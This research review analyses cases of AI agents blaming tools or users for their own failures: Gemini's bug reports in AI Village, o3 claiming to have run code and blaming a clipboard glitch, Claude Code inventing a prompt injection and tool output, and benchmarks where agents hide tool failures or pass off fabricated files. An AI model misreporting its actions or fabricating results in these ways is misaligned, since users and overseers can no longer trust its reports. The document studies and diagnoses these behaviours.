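Gemini revised its account when staff told it that the problems were mainly user error. In the clearest example, from December 2025, Gemini started the week by elaborately documenting supposed computer bugs, according to AI Digest's *Each agent* (2025). After the director corrected it, Gemini wrote in its memory that all the failures it had named and catalogued were "flawed constructs born from my own mistakes".

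The memory entry is stronger evidence than an apology in the chat would have been, because Gemini reads its notes at the start of every session and works from them. Language models tend to agree with people in authority, and an agent caught in a lie may apologize too. But the lesson did not last. The dispute over the chess bugs came later, and in 2026 Gemini wrote a "Hostile Environment Manifesto" that blamed an intelligent adversary operating through the system.

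On June 22, 2026, staff asked all the other agents to help Gemini. AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026) describes how the agents persuaded Gemini to test its theory that something was blocking its network. One command fetched a web page, and another simulated installing a program. Both worked, and Gemini withdrew the theory. The tests gave Gemini its own evidence, whereas staff had mostly told it that it was wrong.

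AI Village's *Saving Gemini* reports that a week later the correction was still in Gemini's memory and Gemini was accepting goals again, but it now blamed bugs instead of an adversary. AI Digest's profile *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, updated in November 2026, reports that the retraction didn't last long. It says the agent has some real browser and text-input problems but still blames the tool before checking, and retracts only when someone shows it the logs.

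These relapses don't show that Gemini was lying. Even if it accepted that past failures were its own fault, it could still mistake the next misclick for a bug, because missing a button looks like clicking a broken one. The relapses do count against calling the blame a confabulated excuse, since Gemini kept returning to the same kind of explanation and acting on it.

One incident fits confabulation better. Gemini began to see a nonexistent chat icon on its toolbar. When it clicked where the icon seemed to be, the calculator opened, and this became the "chat-to-calculator bug". Kozobarich and Horwitz report that Gemini was meanwhile using the real chat to tell other agents that it could not reach them. It is therefore hard to credit Gemini with a stable belief about the fault.

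### Reasoning that mentioned misclicks

The main evidence against Gemini's sincerity comes from the reasoning that the Village displays beside each agent's actions. Kozobarich and Horwitz noticed that both Gemini models had become relaxed in their reasoning, where they favoured the phrase "easy peasy" and often treated problems as simple misclicks. Yet the same agents kept reporting bugs in the chat. If Gemini knew that it had misclicked when it reported a platform failure, the case matches variant C, in which the agent knows the true cause and gives another. The observers raise this possibility but say they cannot settle it.

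They suspect that a separate, smaller model wrote the displayed text. Some of it opened with remarks such as "the user wants me to be Gemini 2.5 today", which would be odd as Gemini's own thinking. They also saw what they took to be a leaked instruction telling a summarizer to write as if the thoughts were its own. Google's developer documentation confirms part of this by describing thought summaries as summarized versions of the model's raw thoughts.

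A summary can change the meaning of what it shortens. Suppose Gemini's raw reasoning was that the button had not responded, the click might have been slightly off, and the page was probably broken. A summarizer with a breezy style could reduce this to a remark about a misclick, which would contradict Gemini's bug report even though the raw reasoning did not. The summary could also be accurate, but nobody outside Google can tell without the raw text. Even raw reasoning may become less informative as models change.

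A second difficulty is that Gemini might have recognized one misclick, corrected it and then reported a different failure as a bug. To show that Gemini misreported a cause it knew, an investigator would have to follow a single failed click from its reasoning to its chat message, but Kozobarich and Horwitz describe only a general pattern.

The bug reports are said to have continued in the agents' memories as well as in the chat. This is evidence of sincerity, because an agent that wanted to mislead others about its misclicks would still need accurate notes for its own later work. People who follow the Village can read these notes too, but the agent is their main reader.

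The same caution applies to evidence that favours the agents. In her November review, Tekofsky reported that staff had not seen any agent state in its reasoning that it intended to lie and then do so. She reports that staff later reviewed 109,000 reasoning summaries and found 64 cases in which an agent expressed an intention to fabricate something and then did. Her examples are invented web addresses and claims about actions that the agents never took, and none involves false blame. Summaries can therefore reveal deliberate fabrication, but a summarizer may have left other cases out.

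### Gemini 3 Pro and the bugs that did not reproduce

Gemini 3 Pro, a newer Google model, joined the Village in November 2025 and also reported bugs. When the director commented that Gemini models were especially prone to misreading their own mistakes as bugs, Gemini 3 Pro asked for a human volunteer to try to reproduce the ones it had reported. The volunteer could not, and the evidence suggested operator error. According to Kozobarich and Horwitz, Gemini 3 Pro then recorded in its memory that it had disproved the bugs through rigorous testing. The entry left out the director's intervention.

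The request for a volunteer suggests that the original reports were sincere. If Gemini 3 Pro had known that the bugs were its own errors, it would have been asking for an independent test that would probably contradict its reports. It may also have been distrustful or unwilling to accept the correction, but neither would make its reports dishonest.

The memory entry misstates who found the error, so it is not false blame, and it is partly true because Gemini 3 Pro did ask for the test. Ordinary compression could have produced the misstatement. Kozobarich observes that the agents' memories keep conclusions but lose the doubts and reasoning behind them. A note that the bugs had failed a test could lose the director's role in the same way and later become a claim of personal credit. Gemini 3 Pro could also have rewritten the story to flatter itself. Either way, it could have been sincere if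 it later repeated the story from memory.

AI Digest's *Gemini 3 Pro*, a profile written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, gives a different account. Gemini 3 Pro "immediately retracted everything" after the director corrected it, apologized and wrote a guide to using the environment. The profile quotes the agent's conclusion, "The environment is stable. We are clumsy", but does not mention the volunteer or the altered memory. The two accounts may describe different stages of one episode, and the original chat and memory entries would show the order. If the accounts conflict, the observers' version deserves more weight, because a model summarizing an agent's history could have relied on the memory that the agent had altered.

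### How one agent's error became another's evidence

Tekofsky reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro's claims about broken interfaces led other agents to doubt their own computers. Kozobarich and Horwitz saw this happen to the Claude agents, which are usually among the steadiest in the Village. Gemini's reports sounded technical and certain, and it gave the faults names such as "the Phantom Edit Desynchronization". Some Claude agents eventually stopped attempting tasks because they believed the environment was broken.

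False bug reports spread easily through the group chat. When Gemini misses a button and reports a bug, every other agent receives the report in its input. When one of them later misses a button, it already has an explanation and posts that it has the bug too. Gemini takes this as confirmation, and both agents may save the supposed bug in their memories.

The second report adds little evidence. Suppose a bug report is three times as likely when there is a real bug as when there is none. Two independent reports then multiply the odds of a real bug by nine. But if the second agent blamed a bug only because it had read the first report, the odds stay at about three times their original value, however many agents repeat the claim. Kozobarich describes the Village's agents as treating agreement as evidence. She also cites an experiment outside the Village in which agents heard other agents present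 persuasive but false evidence about checkable facts, and later stored the falsehoods in memory.

Once the agents held this belief, they could see corrections from staff as part of the problem. At various times they concluded that the administrators were deceiving them about their own experience or committing an "industry standard 'blame the user' fallacy".

If an agent misses a button and wrongly blames a bug because it trusted Gemini, it has made an honest misdiagnosis. An agent that only repeats Gemini's complaint isn't assigning false blame in the strict sense, because the failure wasn't its own. An investigator who counts both kinds of claim as separate bug reports will overestimate how many agents independently reached the same conclusion.

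Agents can also reject a true complaint. Kozobarich describes a game in which agents had to find saboteurs among themselves. A technical failure disrupted one agent, a copy of Claude Opus 4.5 running in Anthropic's coding tool, and the others voted it out. The next day an administrator confirmed that the fault had been real. The agents let their vote stand, and one recorded in its memory that the ejected agent had been "falsely claiming platform issues".

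The group was more useful in June 2026, when agents checked whether Gemini's claims were true rather than how confident it was. GPT-5.4 tried the download page that Gemini had said was blocked, and it loaded normally. This gave the group evidence that did not depend on Gemini's account.

### Classification

Most of Gemini 2.5 Pro's false blame was honest misdiagnosis. It gave the same kind of cause in its chat messages and its memory, acted on it to its own detriment, and asked for help from people who could prove it wrong. After staff explained the misclicks in July 2025, it was also careless in still not checking for them. The imaginary chat icon is closer to a confabulated excuse. Gemini 3 Pro's bug reports also look like honest misdiagnosis, though this judgment is based on a single request for an independent test.

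The evidence does not establish that either model strategically misreported a bug, but it cannot rule out individual cases. To settle a particular case, researchers would need Gemini's raw reasoning when it reported the bug, the click coordinates and the screenshot that followed. Replaying the episode with the bug entries removed from Gemini's memory would show how much those notes contributed to Gemini blaming the software. AI Digest has released more than 1,427 hours of Gemini 2.5 Pro's activity to researchers, which include many failed clicks to study, but the public can see only a summary of the model's reasoning.

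## OpenAI's o3: a clipboard error on a computer that did not exist

Unlike Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had a real computer whose parts sometimes failed, OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model released in April 2025, blamed a clipboard that never existed. *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025), by the nonprofit research lab Transluce, describes tests of a version of o3 that had no tool for running code. The model often claimed to have run programs anyway, and when users found mistakes, it blamed accidents that could only have happened if it had its own computer.

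OpenAI now marks o3 as no longer in production, but the case is still useful. Because the computer did not exist, nobody needs a replay or an uptime record to show that the blame was false. The remaining question is why o3 produced it.

### From a prime number to a closed interpreter

In the best-known conversation, a user asked o3 for a random prime number and o3 gave one. *o3 Will Use Its Tools For You*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces Transluce's summary of what followed. When the user challenged the number, o3 claimed "overwhelming statistical evidence" that it was prime. When pressed further, it said it had checked the number with SymPy, a mathematics library for Python. It also displayed the program's output, including performance figures.

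The number was divisible by 3. Any working primality test would have rejected it immediately, so o3 had to explain how its program could have approved it. It replied that the program had found a real prime, but that it had mistyped the number when copying it from the terminal to the chat, and a clipboard glitch had lost the original. It said it could not recover the original because it had already closed the Python interpreter.

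o3 blamed the copying error for the number failing the user's check, and the closed interpreter for its own inability to produce the right one. In fact, o3 had written down a number without running any program to test it.

In another conversation, on modular arithmetic (arithmetic with remainders), o3 first blamed a discrepancy on the user's setup and later on its own typing. Blaming the setup was false blame in the ordinary sense. Blaming its typing was also false, because o3 hadn't typed anything into a Python session. It admitted to a small, invented mistake while still claiming to have done the calculation on a computer. A count of false blame that included only cases where agents blame something other than themselves would miss the typing explanation.

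### Over a thousand conversations

Human testers noticed the behaviour first. Transluce then used automated investigators, which are AI agents that converse with a model to draw out a particular behaviour. Together, the testers and investigators produced more than 1,000 conversations, which Transluce searched with Docent, its software for finding patterns in large sets of transcripts.

In 71 transcripts, o3 claimed that it could run code on its own laptop "outside of ChatGPT" and copy the numbers into its answer. In 352 instances, it invented detailed justifications for code it had supposedly run. A cluster of 309, the closest to false blame, contained invented explanations for errors. The clipboard story was therefore not an isolated reply, but these counts don't measure how often o3 makes such claims in ordinary use, because the investigators were trying to elicit them.

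Transluce also compared o3 with two earlier reasoning models (o1 and o3-mini) and two GPT-series models, all from OpenAI. The reasoning models falsely claimed to have used a code tool more often than the GPT models did. Transluce warned against drawing general comparisons from this result. Conversations built around one model's weakness can make that model look worse than it would on neutral questions, and another model might invent things in situations these conversations didn't cover.

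### Reasoning the model could no longer read

Transluce proposed a mechanism that resembles the billing agent's lost error message in variant B. OpenAI's system removed the chain of thought behind each reply from the context before the next turn. When the user asked how o3 had arrived at its number, o3 could read the number but not the reasoning that had produced it, so the user was asking for an explanation that o3 lacked the information to give accurately.

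This explains why o3 would invent a cause but doesn't, at first sight, explain why the invented causes protected what it had already said. We might expect a model that was only filling a gap to say sometimes that it had guessed, since guessing is a common reason for a wrong number.

However, much of the protection may follow from the conversation. By the time the user pointed out the error, o3 had already written that a program had run and found the number to be prime. If that were true, the number in the chat could hardly be the one the program had tested, so somebody must have copied it wrongly. A stranger who believed the transcript would probably reach the same conclusion. o3 could therefore have produced the clipboard story without any wish to save face, provided that it took its earlier claim as settled.

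But o3 had grounds to doubt that claim. It had no code tool in these conversations, so its lost reasoning could not have contained a program's output, and it could have answered that it must have been mistaken about running a program. The mechanism explains why o3 did not know how it chose the number, but not why it was confident that software had checked the number.

OpenAI's training of o3 may help explain that confidence. According to OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025), the models use tools within their chains of thought. If o3 had learned to expect calculations there, and the chain of thought then disappeared, the lack of a visible calculation would not have seemed unusual. Transluce tested o3 without the tool, but o3 would still have had the habits it formed while using it. OpenAI later compared o3 and o4-mini with Claude models in a difficult setting that restricted tools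 such as browsing, and found that its own models refused fewer questions but hallucinated more. That fits the explanation, although answering more questions from memory would also produce more errors, even without any confusion about tools.

Discarded reasoning can't be the whole cause. Daniel Johnson of Transluce reported a follow-up finding, which thezvi also reproduced, that the summary of o3's reasoning included a plan to tell the truth, but o3 then made something up. The plan and the reply belonged to the same turn, so the plan was still in the context. If the summary was accurate, o3 failed to use information that it had.

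The other observation concerns o3-mini, which Halstead and Westover asked to work through a short factorization program exactly as written, without skipping steps, and then to state whether it had skipped any. The number was 6,340,427, which is 1,861 × 3,407, but a comment in the code implied that it was prime. According to the summary of its reasoning in their example, o3-mini made a few quick checks, recognized that it had broken the instructions, and decided to tell the user that it had followed them, all before it replied. Halstead and Westover say they chose the example because it was so blatant, but they report that the same prompt often led the model to assure them it had skipped nothing.

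### Stockings, detergent and 36 + 59

People also give confident explanations of processes they cannot observe. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected the classic evidence in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one experiment, shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best. The pairs were identical, but 40% of shoppers chose the pair on the far right and only 12% chose the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the experimenters asked about it, almost everyone denied that it had mattered.

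In another experiment, participants memorized pairs of words, some of which were meant to bring a particular answer to mind. Those who had learned "ocean–moon", for example, were more likely to say Tide when asked to name a detergent. Across the target words, memorizing the pairs raised the frequency of the expected answer from 10% to 20%. Participants rarely cited the word pairs when explaining their answers, and instead said that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mother used it.

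Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour by asking what would plausibly cause it, rather than by observing the actual cause. As evidence, they showed that outsiders who only heard a description of the situation tended to name the same causes as the participants. A similar comparison could help examine o3's excuses. If another model reads the visible conversation and proposes the same copying error, o3's explanation probably came from general knowledge about how numerical errors happen, rather than from any record of its own.

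The shoppers had examined the stockings, though, and were wrong about why they chose a pair, whereas o3 described actions it never took. Human experiments on hidden influences are more like asking o3 "Why did you pick that number?" than asking it "What did your program print?"

Anthropic researchers found a machine version of the first kind of error in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path inside the model estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When asked how it had done this, the model described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1, and then add the tens. It had learned to describe addition differently from how it performed it, presumably because its training text contained human explanations.

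No earlier chain of thought had gone missing in the addition case. The internal calculation was never text, so keeping o3's reasoning in its context would not have given it a full account of where its number came from. The addition result also shows that a model can misdescribe its own work when it has made no mistake and has nothing to hide. But it can't explain why o3 blamed the clipboard, because the model that gave the schoolbook description was not defending an earlier false claim.

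### The case for calling it a lie

Many o3 users thought missing records were too generous an explanation. thezvi's *o3 Is a Lying Liar* collected their complaints soon after the release. One user caught o3 inventing clearly false facts three times in about ten hours of use, once in a draft email that credited him with something he had not done. Another was looking for oatmeal when o3 claimed to have made several phone calls to a café within eight seconds. A third reported that o3 had proposed in its visible reasoning to fabricate an answer to satisfy the user, and had then done so.

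The third report is by far the strongest evidence for a lie. A plan to fabricate shows that the model represented the answer as made up before giving it, whereas an invented phone call shows only that the statement was false. The o3-mini example has the same structure. If such plans preceded the clipboard story, the story would be a strategic misreport, or at least a lie under Carson's definition, which doesn't require an intention to deceive.

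Johnson's finding is evidence against a lie, because o3's reasoning contained a plan to tell the truth that its reply did not follow. A liar's reasoning should instead contain a plan to deceive that the reply conceals. The finding also suggests that the reasoning did not fully control the reply, which weakens the inference from a stated plan to deceive. Such a plan may have caused the false answer, or o3 might have given the same answer without it.

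The implausibility of o3's false claims also makes them harder to classify as lies. thezvi notes with some amusement that nobody makes several calls in eight seconds. An agent that chose its statements for their effect on the user would have reason to choose more believable ones. o3 looks more like Frankfurt's bullshitter, who doesn't care whether a claim is true. But an unconvincing claim can still be a lie, and the copying error was a fairly good excuse by comparison.

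Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, announced that o3 had taken first place on MASK, Ren and colleagues' honesty benchmark. A model could rank first and still invent a great deal, because MASK doesn't count inventions as lies when the model has no consistent belief behind them.

A similar dispute had already arisen over o1. OpenAI published an example in which o1 supplied references even though, by OpenAI's reading, its reasoning suggested that it knew it could not find any. The LessWrong post *Why is o1 so deceptive* argues that o1 must have known that the user wanted real references, since it would say so if asked. But being able to work this out when asked doesn't show that o1 was using that knowledge while it wrote the list. The same goes for o3, which would probably have agreed in a fresh conversation that language models do not own laptops.

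### What the training rewarded

Training could explain why o3's excuses protected it, even if o3 did not plan them. OpenAI trained its reasoning models with outcome-based reinforcement learning, which rewards a model according to its final answer. Transluce suggested that this may encourage blind guessing, because a guess can earn a reward that admitting ignorance cannot. Pretending to run a program might improve accuracy on some training problems by making the model work through the steps, and the habit might then cause false claims elsewhere.

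Halstead and Westover describe the incentive more precisely. A model that has reached an answer by a different method from the one the user asked for can start again, admit the shortcut, or claim to have followed the instructions. If the system that scores its output cannot see the reasoning, the false claim will often score best. They add that lying helps only when the answer is likely to be right, because admitting the shortcut reduces the penalty for a wrong one.

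They tested part of this by giving the factorization task to o1 and to o1-preview, an earlier version that, as they understood it, had not gone through the reinforcement stage of OpenAI's safety training. Across five versions of the prompt, with about 30 attempts each, o1-preview admitted skipping steps 60 times and gave a false assurance 61 times, while o1 admitted it 3 times and gave a false assurance 123 times. These totals are sums of the counts in their table, which do not match the percentages in their text. The difference is large, but it can't be attributed to that one stage because the two models may have differed in other training too.

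The evidence for the condition about confidence is mixed. Removing the comment that implied the number was prime made o3-mini less likely to lie, and Halstead and Westover propose the condition to explain this. But o1 gave a false assurance in all 30 attempts without the comment, compared with 26 of 30 with it, which looks more like a fixed habit than a calculation about when lying is useful. Halstead and Westover also suggest that a request to check some 2,500 factors by hand may be so absurd that a model takes it as an invitation to pretend.

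Sycophancy, the tendency of models to go along with their users, could add to the effect. A user who asks what the program printed has already accepted that there was a program, and supplying some output is easier than correcting the question. This explains how the claims grew more detailed under questioning. It explains the ending less well, because a model that was only being agreeable would have given in when the user proved it wrong. o3 gave up the number, which the user had refuted, but still maintained that there had been a program, which the user had apparently not yet disputed.

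### False claims of tool use after o3

OpenAI later acknowledged the general problem. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that o3 sometimes made false claims about actions it had taken or fabricated prior experiences. The card attributes some deception to reinforcement learning, in which models may learn to "trick" fallible graders even when their reasoning indicates uncertainty.

To reduce this in gpt-5-thinking, the successor to o3, OpenAI gave the model tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them. Some of these tasks involved tools that OpenAI had disabled or made to return error codes. In a browsing test with broken tools, graders classed 61% of o3's responses as deceptive and 11% of gpt-5-thinking's. When a question referred to a missing image, the rates were 87% for o3 and 9% for gpt-5-thinking.

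These figures don't measure false blame. In the broken-tools test the tool really has failed, and the deceptive response is to carry on as if it had worked. But the test does cover false claims to have run a program, which is how the prime-number conversation began, and a model that never makes that claim has no need to blame a clipboard error for the result. OpenAI also defines deception as a reply that misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions, whatever the model believed, so a confabulated program run would count just as a deliberate lie would.

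OpenAI also used an automated monitor to check the models' chains of thought for deception in a large set of conversations representative of real use. It flagged about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's. On an internal set of examples, 81% of the monitor's flags were correct and it caught 84% of the deceptive cases. The share of correct flags depends on how common deception is in the sample, so the 81% may not hold for ordinary traffic. Such a monitor would also be less likely to catch a model that sincerely reasoned from its own false claim.

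OpenAI has continued to test for the problem. For its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the company had GPT-5.4 Thinking write a new final reply to recent conversations with an earlier model, then checked the replies for the kinds of deception described in the GPT-5 card. It added a category called "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", a behaviour it had found in GPT-5.1 Thinking. OpenAI concluded that the release was unlikely to bring a very significant increase in misaligned behaviour, which does not imply that the problem is solved.

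A 2026 forum thread, *GPT-5.5 claims it's trying to call a certain tool and the harness is executing a different tool*, may describe a case similar to o3's clipboard error. GPT-5.5 had made wrong tool calls and blamed the harness, the software that carries them out. The developer replied that a fault might have corrupted the tool's name but could not have turned one valid set of arguments into another. Another commenter cautioned against asking a model about its earlier turns. This is a single unverified report, but unlike o3's computer, the harness existed, so the developer had to rule out a fault in it.

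### Classification

The clipboard story is best classified as a confabulated excuse. OpenAI's system had removed the reasoning behind the number, and when the user asked for an explanation, o3 gave one that fitted its earlier messages. In the modular-arithmetic conversation, o3 blamed one cause and then another, which is evidence against a stable belief. Its original claim to have run a program is a separate falsehood, and the most likely source seems to be a habit acquired in training.

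Some of o3's false accounts in individual conversations may have been strategic misreports. The reports of planned fabrication are too serious to dismiss, but they come from other conversations or from o3-mini, and they rest on summaries of the reasoning. We lack o3's full chain of thought for the turn in which it first mentioned the copying error. Rerunning that turn many times would also help, with the earlier reasoning restored in some runs and a plain reminder that o3 had no code tool in others. If the reminder alone stopped o3 from blaming the clipboard, o3 had probably been reasoning from a false premise. If o3 noted the reminder and blamed the clipboard anyway, the case for a lie would be much stronger.

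## Agents whose tools really do fail

o3's clipboard excuse had to be false, because o3 had no clipboard. Most agents have real tools that sometimes break, so an agent can report a real fault and still be wrong about what it caused.

### A real fault and an invented attack

Jeff Huber (2026), in *When Your AI Pair Programmer Starts Making Sh\*t Up*, describes a programming session in the early hours of May 30, 2026. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was using Claude Opus 4.8 to write changes to his app. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, reviewed the changes, and most that passed went into the project automatically. The session was very long and had been compacted repeatedly. Huber also mentions "some genuinely flaky tool output that night", but doesn't say which tools or results he means.

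Claude first made an ordinary mistake. At about 2:32, it sent the command to merge a change together with the command to read Codex's verdict, so the merge went through before Claude could see that Codex had blocked it. Claude blamed its own batching of commands. Five minutes later, while describing a follow-up change, it wrote that it had come across a prompt injection, which is text planted in material an agent reads to make it follow someone else's instructions. It then searched for such text, found none, and withdrew the claim before publishing it.

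At 2:51 Claude made the claim again, this time to Huber and about a different file, and asked how he wanted to proceed. Huber chose to investigate, then asked whether the attack was real, and Claude replied that it had hallucinated the attack. Huber then asked for a handover document with no hallucinations. In that document Claude wrote that a command had returned a long, obviously bogus run of numbers. The command had in fact returned an empty list, and Claude corrected the error on rereading.

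Only a small part of this story is true. Some tool output was unreliable, and by Claude's account at least one command had silently returned nothing. That made it reasonable to suspect the connection between the agent and its tools, though the suspicion could still be wrong, since a working command also returns an empty list when there is nothing to list. Claude invented the injected instructions and the bogus numbers. Huber thinks it drew on ideas that its context had made prominent. Its operating manual was full of warnings about prompt injection, and the unreliable output had suggested a broken connection.

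The second telling of the injection story looks most like an excuse. Huber had just asked Claude whether it was OK, because it seemed to be making a lot of mistakes, and an attack would have made those mistakes easier to forgive. But if Claude wanted an excuse, it had little reason to pick one it had retracted 12 minutes earlier and that a simple search could refute. The retraction also counts against an honest misdiagnosis, because Claude did not consistently treat the attack as real.

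The proof that the attack was invented has a gap. Claude first wrote that the text had appeared in a tool's output and was not in the file itself. Searching files can't refute that, because faulty output might contain text that the file does not. Claude later said the text appeared nowhere in the session, but the search it cited covered only two files. The log of raw tool results would settle the question, but Huber's article doesn't reproduce it. Claude narrated much of the article and selected the quotations, and an account from a model that has just invented several events is weak evidence, even when the model admits fault.

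### When blame is partly true

A real fault can make it hard to decide whether the agent's own action caused the failure. Suppose the billing service was down when the agent sent the wrong date, "03/2026". Either problem alone would have made the call fail, so "the service was down" is a true explanation that leaves out the other cause. If the agent knew the date was wrong, the remark is a palter.

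Now suppose the outage lasted five minutes and the agent kept sending the wrong date for an hour. The outage explains the first failure but not why the user still has no total. If the agent blames the outage for the missing total, its claim is false, even though the outage happened.

An investigator therefore has to check separately whether a fault occurred, whether it caused this particular failure, and whether any details the agent added are true. Claude was right that some output was unreliable, but it invented the details. Gemini's bug reports in the AI Village similarly mixed real and imagined faults.

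The second claim is more reasonable for some errors than for others. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) distinguishes errors by the response they call for. A dropped connection should clear, so retrying makes sense. An agent can't fix a permission denial, so it should stop and tell the user. A missing file has no single correct response. By the same reasoning, an agent usually has good reason to blame the environment after a permission denial, but not yet after a "file not found" message, because it may have written the wrong path.

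### Cancelled calls and invented results

Other users of Claude Code with Opus 4.8 reported that the agent hid real faults. *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (2026) summarizes their complaints on GitHub, where Anthropic tracks problems with the product. When one of several simultaneous tool calls fails, Claude Code may cancel the others, whose results then come back empty or with a cancellation notice. In issue 63538, the model reportedly filled such gaps with the output it expected and with a user instruction that nobody had given. According to issue 63884, it also reported results before parallel tasks had finished.

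*Two unrelated Claude Code Opus 4.8 failures hit the same week* (Yurukusa, 2026) describes a flight search in which the model quoted $891 per person before the search had returned anything. The real price was about $645. Yurukusa calls the invented price roughly double, but it was 38% too high. In another report, a user inspected the raw session record and found no trace of a tool call that the model claimed to have made.

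Like Huber's report, these are uncontrolled, and they are also second-hand. Both summaries come from the same developer, and the first advertises a $19 handbook on the problem. It also says the model has no intent to deceive, but a mismatch between the model's words and the log can't establish that. Empty slots can't explain every case, since Yurukusa's flight example involves a slow result and doesn't mention a cancelled call.

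Yurukusa found no announcement of a fix by June 12, 2026. The Prompt Shelf (2026), a website about AI coding tools, wrote that month that Anthropic had not officially acknowledged the issues about invented output. But its links point to a different Anthropic project from the one where Yurukusa says users filed the issues, so it is a weak source for this claim. Some users said that going back to Opus 4.7 solved the problem, but Yurukusa says there was no controlled test. An obvious one would cancel the same batch of calls under both models, then replay the batch with the missing results restored.

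### Breaking tools on purpose

*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled test of whether agents admit that a tool has failed. The title borrows from research on employees who hide bad news from their superiors. The benchmark has 200 tasks of five types across eight scenarios, such as medicine and education, and each task has an obstacle that the agent ought to report. GPT-5 judged the final answers of 11 models. The table gives the share of tasks in which the models hid the problem.

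| Obstacle | What counted as hiding it | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The file-reading tool does not work | Answering without mentioning the failure or another source | 62.5% | 27.5% (GPT-4.1) | 97.5% (Kimi-k2) |
| The file does not contain the answer | Answering without saying so | 76.4% | 55.0% (Llama-3.1-405B) | 90.0% (Kimi-k2) |
| The file is unreadable, but a similar one is nearby | Using the other file without saying so | 53.6% | 2.5% (Llama-3.1-405B) | 90.0% (GLM-4.5) |
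| There is no download tool | Not reporting that the download failed | 72.0% | 30.0% (Gemini-2.5-Pro) | 97.5% (two models) |
| The file to download does not exist | Not reporting that the download failed | 60.7% | 0% (GPT-5) | 82.5% (DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus) |

In the two download tasks, some agents wrote the missing file themselves and passed it off as the real one. They did this in 22.3% of cases when they had no download tool and 45.0% when the file did not exist. Guo and colleagues counted a case as honest if the file or the reply contained a hint that the file was synthetic. GPT-5 also often made up files but labelled them as synthetic, which partly explains its low scores on this measure.

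Guo and colleagues then changed the instructions for three of the models that had done badly. On the file-reading tasks, telling the agents not to guess and to report anything unusual cut the rate from 63.8% to 25.0% for DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, from 77.5% to 30.0% for GLM-4.5, and from 83.3% to 50.0% for Kimi-k2. In their abstract, they call the reductions limited, which seems too pessimistic for DeepSeek and GLM. Dropping the requirement to answer in a fixed format, such as choosing one of several options, lowered the rate by 22.5 to 40 percentage points. When they removed the follow-up task from the download tasks, agents hid fewer failed downloads but did not make up fewer files.

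The paper offers two explanations. Training favours answers that look helpful and complete, even when the agent lacks the information. A tool error is also a weak signal, because it reaches the agent as a short message with no instruction about what to do next. The agent may treat it as a minor glitch and fill in the missing information from what it already knows.

### Whether "deceivers" is the right word

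Guo and colleagues define upward deception by the condition Φ(R, g) > Φ(τ, g), where g is the user's goal, τ is the full record of what the agent did, R is its final report, and Φ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. By this definition, an agent deceives whenever its report indicates success but the record shows failure. The definition doesn't mention belief or intention, so it is close to Jones and Bergen's broad sense of deception and would include an agent that never noticed the fault.

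The paper also makes a stronger claim, that agents often know they lack the information and deliberately conceal this. It cites logs in which a confident answer follows a line such as "Extracted value: None". Such a line shows that the truth was available in the context, as Taylor and Bergen's definition requires, but not that the agent was using it when it wrote its answer. The fixed formats weaken the claim further, because an agent told to reply only with one of several options has nowhere to mention a broken tool.

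The made-up files are better evidence of lying. An agent that writes a patient's medical record, saves it under the requested name and reports a successful download can hardly have mistaken its own writing for a download, at least at that moment. If it internally represented the file as its own work, the report was a lie by Carson's definition. Researchers could test this by asking the agent where the file came from when it has nothing to gain from the false answer.

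Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, tested whether the strength of the failure signal affects a model's honesty. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for values that only a tool could supply, such as the balance of a fictional account, and had the tool return something unusable. Under a typical operator's instructions, the model was never dishonest when the tool returned the status "error". When the status was "ok" but a redaction mark had replaced the value, 45.3% of its responses were dishonest, and most of these presented a value the model did not have. The rate across all kinds of failure was 14.1%.

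This supports the idea that weak signals cause fabrication, but it makes one of Guo and colleagues' results harder to explain. Their broken file-reading tools also returned error messages, yet the agents hid the failure 62.5% of the time. The agent framework is probably not the reason, because Guo and colleagues used smolagents, and Sethi and colleagues also found no dishonesty after explicit errors when they used smolagents with its standard prompt. The tasks may matter more, since Gemini had no plausible way to guess a fictional account balance, whereas Guo and colleagues' agents could often guess an option or take an answer from somewhere else. The models also differed, so this comparison can't isolate the cause.

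When the signs of a fault are weak, "deceiver" is often too strong a word. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found that between 6% and 26% of runs with a faulty tool ended in a confident fabrication, usually because the agent accepted bad data on first contact without detecting a problem. Those agents could not have been hiding a fault they had not noticed. The study also gives a reason to be cautious about automated judges. Two of them agreed only moderately when sorting agents' behaviour into types (κ = 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement), but much better when comparing answers with the truth (κ = 0.91). Guo and colleagues relied on a single judge, though they gave it fairly simple questions.

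The benchmark therefore shows that agents often mislead users about what happened, which is enough to call their reports deceptive in the broad sense. Calling the agents "deceivers" suggests that they intend to mislead, and only the made-up files come close to showing that intent.

### Working tools with unlikely answers

An agent may also distrust a tool that works. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) gave 19 models 1,000 tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In 750 of them, the model needed a tool, and the tool returned a value chosen to contradict what the model had probably learned in training. The other 250 were controls that the model should have answered without a tool.

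Models seldom ignored a result once they had it. The median model ignored the returned value in 2.8% of the 750 tasks, and 17 of the 19 models did so in less than 6%. The exceptions were Llama-3.1-70B, at 11.2%, and Llama-3.1-8B, at 30.4%. No model added invented details to a result in more than 2.5% of tasks. Not calling the tool at all was much more common, occurring in 11.8% to 28.5% of tasks.

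Excluding the two Llama models, the median rate of ignored results was 12.2% in finance and 0.7% in cybersecurity. These rates come from a stricter automatic count that can also penalize faithful paraphrases. Soni suggests that remembered share prices and market values compete with what the tool returns, but does not claim to know where the replacement values came from.

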